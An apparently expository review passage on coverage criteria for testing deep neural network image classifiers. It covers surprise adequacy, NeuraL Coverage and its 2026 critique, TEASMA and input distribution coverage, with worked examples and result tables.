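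Chen and colleagues also tested the first four networks in the table after lowering the upper bound to exclude the most surprising tenth of all test inputs, as a tester might to filter out irrelevant ones. For FGSM images, the LSA correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on MNIST and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. This makes sense if most of the excluded inputs were adversarial, because a suite with more of them then has fewer inputs left to fill intervals, and its coverage can be lower.

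For suites of ordinary inputs, no correlation between coverage and error rate reached 0.25. This result is not conclusive because, as the paper acknowledges, random suites of the same size hardly differ in their error rates. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 32% of ImageNet photographs, so a random thousand will contain about 317 mistakes, give or take 15, which leaves very little variation for coverage to predict. A stronger test would deliberately build ordinary suites with error rates ranging from perhaps 10% to 60%.

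### Counting causes of failure

A hundred misclassified images may all fail for the same reason, such as a missing kind of training example. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) therefore group similar mistakes and count each group as one fault. They describe each misclassified image by features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and cluster the images by those features. A test suite detects a fault if it contains at least one image from the corresponding cluster.

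Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that, among equal-sized suites of ordinary images, the coverage criteria, including surprise coverage, did not correlate with the number of faults. They found this even though this definition of a fault should suit surprise coverage, since a varied suite ought to find more kinds of mistake.

Geometric diversity did correlate, and it does not use the tested network at all. It is the determinant of $VV^{\top}$, where each row of $V$ holds the features of one image. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, and two nearly identical ones with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of 0.01. However, the comparison somewhat favored geometric diversity over surprise coverage, because VGG-16 supplied the features for both the diversity score and the fault clusters. A suite that is spread out in those features will tend to hit more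 clusters.

### Predicting the share of faults found

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, reached what looks like the opposite result with the same fault clusters. They do not treat coverage as a measure of adequacy in its own right. Instead they learn, separately for each network, how coverage translates into the share of faults that a suite detects:

1. Cluster the network's mistakes on its own training set into faults. This gave between 191 and 3,118 faults per network.
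2. Draw many random subsets of the training set in a wide range of sizes, with 300 subsets of each size. For each subset, compute the coverage and the share of faults it detects.
3. Fit a curve or a regression tree that predicts the share of faults from the coverage.
4. Compute the coverage of a new, unlabelled test suite and read off the predicted share.

Across the training subsets, the rank correlation between coverage and the number of faults detected was at least 0.99 for both LSA and DSA on all eight combinations of dataset and network.

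The sizes of the subsets explain much of the contrast with the earlier study. Larger subsets fill more intervals and also contain more mistakes, so the two numbers rise together even if surprise has nothing to do with faults. Take a network that misclassifies 5% of its inputs, with mistakes spread evenly over 100 faults. Let the surprise scores be pure noise, spread evenly over 1,000 intervals. The expected values are:

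| Inputs in the suite | Surprise coverage | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 91.8% |

Across these sizes the rank correlation is perfect, and a fitted curve would predict the faults well. Among suites of 1,000 inputs, coverage would predict nothing. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compare four measures, but they do not include an obvious baseline, a regression on the number of inputs alone. Their test suites are also random subsets. The method would be most useful for a non-random suite, such as one from a single camera, because the number of inputs could be badly misleading there.

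Researchers have compared surprise coverage with a mutation score. The score uses mutants, which are slightly altered copies of the trained network, made for instance by shuffling some of a neuron's weights. An input kills its class in a mutant if the original network classifies the input correctly and the mutant does not. The score is the number of kills, counting each class at most once per mutant, divided by the number of mutants times the number of classes. With two mutants and ten digit classes, a suite that kills two classes in one mutant and three in the other scores 5/20 = 0.25.

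The table gives the root mean square error of the predictions on suites drawn from the test set. An error of 0.2 means the prediction is typically off by about 20 percentage points.

| Data and network | From the mutation score | From DSA coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, eight-layer network | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
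| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| House numbers, VGG-16 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The published averages are 0.09 for the mutation score and 0.17 for DSA coverage, though the mean of the eight DSA values given above is 0.16. DSA coverage did better in two of the eight cases. It took about a fifth of the computing time that the mutation score did, so it could be a reasonable choice when mutants take too long to run.

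LSA coverage was a much worse predictor. It fitted the training subsets almost perfectly, but on two networks the actual share of faults in the test suites was about eight times the predicted share. A tester who relied on it would keep collecting images long after the suite was good enough.

Even for DSA, full coverage is a poor target. On seven of the eight networks, subsets of the training set detected nearly all the faults with coverage below 70%. On two of those seven, coverage was below 40%. A rule such as "stop at 80%" would mean something different for every network, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give this as their reason for fitting a separate curve each time.

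### Coverage research in 2025 and 2026

Many tools use coverage to guide test generation as well as to measure the tests. Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey describes a typical program, which alters existing inputs, keeps the versions that raise coverage and alters those again. This approach assumes that more coverage makes errors more likely to turn up. The survey lists the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge, along with the lack of standardized evaluation. If surprise coverage were the guide, the program would keep any image that reached an empty interval, and only the hand-set upper bound would stop it from filling the remaining intervals with meaningless images.

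Practical problems have also made the measures hard to compare. *ADEPT* describes research code that depends on broken packages or was never released, and cites interviews in which engineers complained of the same problems. Besides LSA, DSA and boundary coverage, the ADEPT toolkit runs neuron coverage, two kinds of mutation score and input distribution coverage, which works on features learned from the inputs. The paper presents the toolkit but doesn't compare the measures. Its list of main settings for LSA and DSA doesn't include score bounds or the number of intervals, so those values need to be reported with any published surprise coverage figure.

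## Coverage criteria based on the distribution of a layer's outputs

Surprise coverage reduces each input to a single number, so it loses the direction in which the input is unusual. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the training traces are centered on (0,0), with a variance of 1 in every direction. One test suite contains a thousand copies of an image whose trace is (3,0). Another contains a thousand different images whose traces are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 3 centered on (0,0). Every image in both suites has an MDSA of 3, so both suites cover only the same interval.

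A criterion can tell the two suites apart only if it considers all of a suite's traces together. NeuraL Coverage (NLC) does this by measuring how widely the suite's activations spread within each layer. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) proposed NLC in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They considered the layer a better unit of measurement than the single neuron because a layer's neurons process an input jointly.

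### Eight requirements

They started from a list of what a coverage criterion for neural networks should do:

1. Treat neuron outputs as continuous numbers, without thresholds or intervals.
2. Capture how the neurons of a layer vary together.
3. Describe how the layer's outputs are distributed.
4. Respond to density, so that crowded and sparse regions count differently.
5. Allow the tester to build in knowledge from the training data.
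6. Run as matrix operations, which modern hardware handles quickly.
7. Update at little cost when a new input arrives.
8. Need no settings.

By their own assessment, none of twelve earlier criteria fully meets any of the first four. Surprise coverage gets partial credit for describing the distribution, but it sorts scores into intervals and needs bounds set by hand. Its LSA and DSA versions are also slow to update.

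NLC was designed around the list, so the fact that it satisfies every item is not evidence that it finds faults. The list also leaves out some properties that coverage has in ordinary software testing, such as a maximum, and that omission later became the main point of dispute.

### The formula, and a clown

For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activations over the test suite. For a layer, it uses the covariance matrix, which holds every neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of every pair of neurons elsewhere. With $\Sigma^l$ for this matrix in layer $l$ and $m_l$ for the number of neurons in the layer, the formula is

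$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|\Sigma^{l}_{ij}\right|$$

MDSA also uses a covariance matrix, but it computes the matrix from the training traces and keeps it fixed, whereas NLC updates its matrix as test inputs arrive. In the opening example, NLC is 0 for the thousand copies and 2.25 for the circle.

This example adapts the clown that Pei and colleagues used to motivate neuron coverage. Suppose a layer has a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron. An ordinary face produces the trace (4,2) and a red car produces (2,4). Each neuron has a variance of 1, and the covariance is −1 because one neuron is high when the other is low. NLC averages the absolute values of the four entries in the covariance matrix, which gives 1. The table shows the effect of adding a third image to the suite.

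| Third image | Trace | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Face with a huge nose | (6,0) | 2.67 | −2.67 | 2.67 |
| Clown | (4,4) | 0.89 | −0.44 | 0.67 |

The clown image lowers NLC, even though this tester needs it most because it is the first to activate both neurons together. Both positive and negative covariances add to NLC, so an image that weakens a correlation in the suite can reduce the total. The huge-nose image raises NLC because it extends the existing pattern. Even an exact copy of that image would raise NLC further, from 2.67 to 2.75, because it gives an extreme value more weight.

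### Updating the matrix

A program doesn't have to keep the old traces. If it has processed $n$ inputs with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a new batch of $n'$ inputs has mean $\mu'$ and covariance $\Sigma'$, the combined matrix is

$$\frac{n\Sigma+n'\Sigma'}{n+n'}+\frac{nn'}{(n+n')^2}(\mu-\mu')(\mu-\mu')^{\top}$$

For the huge nose, the first term adds 2/3 to each variance and the second adds 2, giving the 2.67 in the table. The program can also start from the matrix of the training data, or keep a separate matrix for each class.

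Yuan and colleagues knew that adding inputs can reduce variance, so they accept an update only if it increases the value and otherwise restore the old matrix. The program would therefore discard the clown.

### What the matrix captures

The design is meant to capture four properties of a layer's outputs: divergence, correlation, shape and density. Variance measures divergence, or how widely each neuron's activations spread, and covariance measures correlation. The covariance matrix is meant to capture shape because it records the stretching and rotation that turn a round cloud of random points into an elongated, tilted one. For density, Yuan and colleagues give a two-neuron example in which a few outliers raise the summed matrix from 13.2 to 13.4 and a new cluster raises it to 14.6. Extra points in an already crowded region don't change it.

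NLC captures shape and density only in a limited sense. A covariance matrix can describe an ellipse, but it cannot show whether the ellipse has a hole. In the earlier example, a neuron's activations for 7s gather near 0 and near 10. Adding an image with an activation of 5, in the gap between the two groups, lowers the variance, so NLC gives the image no value.

### Telling varied suites from padded ones

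The evaluation covered nine networks: CIFAR-10 and ImageNet versions of three image classifiers and an image generator, plus a classifier of film reviews. Nobody knows the correct coverage of a test suite, so Yuan and colleagues built suites whose order they thought was obvious. They padded 100 test images with noisy copies to make two suites, one the size of the original test set and one ten times that size. They expected the original test set to score highest and the smaller padded suite lowest.

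The table gives the increase in coverage over the training data for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Surprise coverage is measured here as the number of fixed-width intervals that a test suite filled.

| Criterion | Original test set | Padded, ten times the size | Padded, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| LSA coverage | 44 | 69 | 83 |
| DSA coverage | 146 | 426 | 307 |
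| MDSA coverage | 73 | 93 | 100 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

NLC produced the expected order for all seven classifiers, while surprise coverage almost never did, whatever the interval width. On this network, all three versions of surprise coverage gave a higher score to a hundred images with noise than to ten thousand different images, because they measure dissimilarity to the training data, which noise increases.

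NLC appears to grow with the number of inputs, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that it responds to their diversity and that the older criteria respond to their quantity. Both padded suites come from 100 images, but for five of the seven classifiers, the suite with ten times as many noisy copies got between 8 and 12 times the NLC coverage. A covariance is an average, so more copies of the same images should hardly change it, and the increase apparently comes from something in the procedure.

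The image generator provides better evidence because it draws pictures of a requested class, so a tester can remove either pictures or whole classes. For the CIFAR-10 generator, NLC was 1,052 with all 32,000 inputs. It fell to 654 with a tenth of the inputs in every class, and to 281 with all the inputs for half of the classes. The suite with half the classes is five times as large as the one with every class reduced, so the number of inputs cannot explain its lower score. LSA coverage with a medium interval width ranked these two suites in the opposite order, with 181 for the suite with half the classes and 136 for the other.

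### Telling errors from alterations

They tested the link with faults by attacking the CIFAR-10 training images with the Carlini–Wagner method and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps. Over 98% of the attacks on ResNet50 succeeded.

| Criterion | Ordinary test images | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2.15% | 0.90% | 1.43% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0% | 2.73% | 23.22% |
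| LSA coverage | 44 | 0 | 115 |
| DSA coverage | 146 | 336 | 785 |
| MDSA coverage | 73 | 0 | 372 |
| NLC | 1.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 |

NLC, DSA coverage and strong activation coverage were higher for attacked images on all three classifiers. The zero for LSA is probably a numerical failure, since the computation produced infinite values.

Attacking the 10,000 test images with PGD raised their NLC from 1.0 to 8.6, so the number of images doesn't explain the PGD result. This check matters because attacking the training images produced about five times as many attacked images as ordinary ones, and NLC may grow with the number of images.

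Yuan and colleagues checked whether the criteria respond to errors or only to alterations. They altered 1,000 test images in the same way but kept only alterations that left the prediction unchanged. A criterion that responds to errors should score these images below the full test set. DSA coverage was 463 for the PGD versions, about three times the test set's 146, so it clearly responds to alteration. NLC was 0.20 for the PGD versions and 1.0 for the test set.

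Size may explain this apparent success for NLC, because the altered suite was only a tenth of the size of the test set. On the other two classifiers, the altered suite's NLC was 10% to 12% of the test set's, about what one would expect if NLC grew in proportion to the number of images. The comparison should have included the same 1,000 images without the alterations.

### Guiding the search for errors

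NLC did best as a guide for generating tests. Starting from 1,000 test images, a program repeatedly altered an image, such as by changing its contrast, rotating it or blurring it, and kept the new version if it raised coverage. The program ran for 10,000 rounds or six hours. The baseline kept every random alteration. The table shows how many images were misclassified and how many were kept for ResNet50.

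| Guide | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random alteration | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| LSA coverage | 73 of 93 | 7,246 of 10,000 |
| DSA coverage | 743 of 889 | 24 of 31 |
| MDSA coverage | 210 of 284 | – |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 74% to 84% of the images that the surprise criteria kept, not far below NLC's 87%, but these criteria kept far fewer images. Once a suite has filled the easily reached intervals, small alterations to an image rarely reach a new one, while a continuous measure such as NLC can always rise a little. DSA also took so long to compute that few alterations could be tried in six hours.

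Images found with NLC scored as more natural than randomly altered images on two standard measures. On ImageNet, the errors found with NLC covered 732 classes, compared with 595 for random alteration. The comparison did not include a search guided by the network's own uncertainty, which would have been a harder baseline to beat because uncertainty is good at finding mistakes.

NLC is fast, taking 4.4 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.3 for neuron coverage, 14.3 for MDSA, 37.3 for LSA and 432.5 for DSA. Yuan and colleagues call MDSA coverage infeasible on ImageNet because it needs too much memory, but their estimate assumes one matrix per class over the neurons of all layers together. For ResNet50, that would be about 760 billion numbers. Users of surprise scores normally choose one layer, and MDSA's inventors computed it on ImageNet that way.

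### The critical review of 2026

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, January 2026) questions both NLC's formula and the experiments behind it. Two of its co-authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also co-invented surprise adequacy, so they have a stake in a rival measure, which the paper presents as an example of how to turn an unbounded score into a proper criterion. The paper thanks the third inventor, Robert Feldt, for feedback. Another co-author, Paolo Tonella, also co-wrote the replication in which surprise adequacy did badly. Readers can check most of the paper's objections by hand.

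Their first objection is that coverage can fall when a tester adds an input. If two inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs at 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did. The clown example shows the same problem with two neurons.

Accepting an input only if it increases the score does not solve this, because the result then depends on the order of the inputs. If 10 and −10 come first, the program discards the other two and reports 100. If 5 and −5 come first, the program accepts all four and reports 62.5, so the larger suite can still score lower than the smaller one.

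The reviewers shuffled each test set 20 times to see how much the order of the inputs affects NLC. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest NLC as a percentage of the highest.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| VGG16 | 4.2% | 10.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.8% | 8.7% |

A 10% difference makes it harder for a team to tell whether this month's suite is better than last month's. But it is too small to overturn the original rankings, where suites usually differed by a factor of two or more.

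The third objection is that NLC has no known maximum, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. A maximum must exist for a given network and images with a limited range of pixel values, but its value is unknown. NLC also depends on the scale of the activations, so multiplying a layer's activations by ten multiplies its NLC by 100.

NLC therefore fits neither form of adequacy criterion that Zhu and colleagues describe, the score from 0 to 1 or the stopping rule. Here is how it compares with surprise coverage:

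| Measure | Can an added input lower it? | Does order matter? | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC, formula alone | Yes | No | None known |
| NLC, increases only | Yes, if it comes early | Yes | None known |
| Surprise coverage, fixed bounds | No | No | 100% |

The reviewers are right about this. NLC measures how spread out a test suite is, and calling it coverage implies a property it lacks. But passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that a measure is useful. Surprise coverage passes them, yet it had little connection with natural errors among suites of equal size.

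Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper does address NLC's lack of a maximum. They argue that full coverage would be misleading anyway, since CIFAR-10's training data alone can bring plain neuron coverage to 100% without exercising everything the network can do. They advise developers to push NLC as high as they can. This advice works for a program that generates tests, but it doesn't help a team decide whether to release a product. The reviewers accept NLC for generating tests, apart from the problem of falling values.

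### Losing the structure of the layers

The reviewers also object to adding up the matrix. They give two matrices for three neurons:

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

In the left matrix, the middle neuron correlates weakly with both of the others, while in the right matrix, two neurons correlate strongly and the third is independent. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same for both. The sum also counts every covariance twice, once on each side of the diagonal. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, covariances make up 999,000 of the million entries.

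Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant, which measures the volume the traces fill. The determinant is 56 for the left matrix and 48 for the right. It also handles the clown correctly. The face and the car lie on a line, which has no volume, so their determinant is 0. Adding the huge nose leaves it at 0, and adding the clown raises it to 0.59.

As in LSA, a single inactive neuron makes the determinant zero for the whole layer, however varied the test suite is. Different matrices can also have the same determinant. The reviewers mention that the determinant takes more computation and concede that it would not stop the values from falling or give them a maximum.

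The reviewers' objection to adding up the layers is more damaging. They found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total for every network and dataset. The total therefore mostly reflects that one layer, even though NLC is supposed to free the tester from choosing a layer. The reviewers recommend reporting each layer separately or rescaling the layers before adding them.

For VGG16 on ImageNet, the spread the reviewers report is possible only if NLC stayed below 8 in every run, but the original paper gives an increase of 20,327 for the same network's test set. The reviewers do not discuss this discrepancy. The original program may have measured each batch's gain from the same starting point and added up the gains. The totals would then be far too large and would grow with the number of inputs, as they did for the noisy copies. This is a guess, but the code is public, so someone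 could check it.

### Disputed orderings

The remaining objections concern Yuan and colleagues' assumption that they knew the correct order of the suites. The reviewers argue that diversity depends on the observer. Two images that look alike to a person can produce very different activations, so noisy copies of 100 images may be diverse when judged by the network's activations.

To support this, they compared histograms of activation values for the full CIFAR-10 test set with those for various padded suites, and repeated the comparison over 20 trainings of the network. A smaller divergence means a closer match.

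| Source of the 100 images | Divergence from the full test set |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.000059 |
| One from each of 100 clusters | 0.000080 |
| All from one cluster | 0.0114 |

Copies of 100 random images reproduce the test set's average activations almost perfectly, but this is a weak counterexample because a small sample can match a population's averages without containing its variety. A hundred randomly chosen people, for example, can closely match a country's average height and income. The reviewers' other measure of diversity is coarse. It sorts the test set into 40 clusters and counts how many a suite reaches, so 40 well-chosen images get the maximum score.

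Their argument that coverage is separate from finding faults is stronger. A suite of only adversarial images finds many errors but may leave ordinary driving scenes or handwriting untested. In conventional software, too, a single test that exposes a bug covers less code than a broad suite that exposes none. A good coverage criterion therefore need not score the adversarial suite higher.

The reviewers also dispute that altered images with unchanged predictions make a weak suite. They argue that the alterations push images towards the decision boundary, where a retrained network might go wrong. They created 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network by introducing mistakes that developers typically make. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the mutants and the altered ones exposed 46, a slight difference. The reviewers also describe altering the test set, while the original experiment compared 1,000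 altered images with 10,000 ordinary ones. Their result therefore suggests that altered images are about as useful as ordinary ones, but it does not test the original ordering.

For future comparisons, the reviewers recommend using real or planted faults and nested test suites, each containing the one before. Faults are a sensible target, but nested suites bring back the problem of suite size from the *TEASMA* experiments. The reviewers call the test-generation experiment properly designed, and it remains the best evidence for NLC.

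### Counting combinations of input features

Other criteria describe a distribution and still have a maximum value. One of them, input distribution coverage, uses the distribution of the inputs and does not depend on the network under test. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) train a variational autoencoder on the training data. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it compresses images into numbers that each roughly follow a standard normal distribution over the training set. Ideally, each number describes one feature, such as the size or position of an object.

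The procedure then has four steps:

1. Remove test inputs that a separate detector judges to be out-of-distribution.
2. Compress the rest, and ignore any of the numbers that hardly vary.
3. Divide the range of each remaining number into intervals of equal probability.
4. Count the combinations of intervals that occur in the suite, as a share of those that are possible.

In their example, the inputs are simple drawings of shapes. The detector removes an all-black image from a suite of four. Five numbers matter, and each is divided into four intervals, giving 20 intervals to cover. The three remaining images cover 11 of them (55%). Two more images, generated to cover the missing intervals, raise coverage to 100%.

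A stricter tester can count pairs of features, such as "large and on the left". Five numbers form ten pairs with 16 combinations each, or up to 160 in all. Each image covers one combination per pair, so three images can cover at most 30. The earlier *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) required tests to cover every combination of all the numbers, which would be around $10^{81}$ combinations for some of the datasets that Dola and colleagues used.

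Adding an input can't lower this coverage, and the order of the inputs doesn't affect it. But computing it requires choosing many settings, including the detector, the autoencoder, the number of intervals and the size of the combinations.

Dola and colleagues report that coverage correlates positively with the number of fault-revealing inputs in a test suite, and that it is more sensitive to variation in the tests than neuron-based criteria are. As Abbasishahkoo and colleagues point out, out-of-distribution inputs don't count toward coverage, so meaningless images cannot inflate it. Unfamiliar but legitimate inputs don't count either. If the training data had no night scenes and the out-of-distribution detector rejected them, a suite could reach 100% coverage without including a night scene. The criterion also gives the same result for an excellent network and a broken one if both were trained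 on the same data.

The follow-up *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) generates images from combinations of features and can aim at rare ones. Dola and colleagues report that it targets rare, fault-revealing inputs more effectively than existing methods.

The abbreviation "IDC" can be misread. In *NPC* (2022), it stands for importance-driven coverage, a criterion based on neurons in the network under test. *NPC* introduces neuron path coverage, which traces the most influential neurons from layer to layer and counts the different paths. Neuron path coverage could distinguish test suites of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors, and most of these criteria lack that kind of evidence.

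### Causal relations and output probabilities

Causality-aware coverage also models how neurons depend on one another. In *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, Ji describes the network as a graph of causes and effects and measures how many of the inferred causal relations between neurons a test suite exercises. Yuanyuan Yuan, the first author of the NLC paper, also co-authored this criterion. It is abbreviated "CC", but in the NLC experiments "CC" refers to a different criterion that counts clusters of traces.

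According to *DL_CC*, the code release for causality-aware coverage, this criterion outperformed earlier ones on ordinary inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs. A backdoor input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small sticker, that someone has secretly trained the network to respond to. Adversarial and backdoor inputs are designed to make the network behave abnormally, so a criterion's response to them is weaker evidence about how it responds to natural errors.

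Lightweight probabilistic coverage, from 2025, measures coverage on the vector of class probabilities instead of on the hidden layers. Its developers tested it on judging how varied a dataset is, choosing data for retraining and guiding test generation, and found it much more effective than coverage based on neuron activations. This is consistent with the success of simple uncertainty scores at finding mistakes. Like those scores, it probably misses unfamiliar inputs that the network gets wrong with high confidence.
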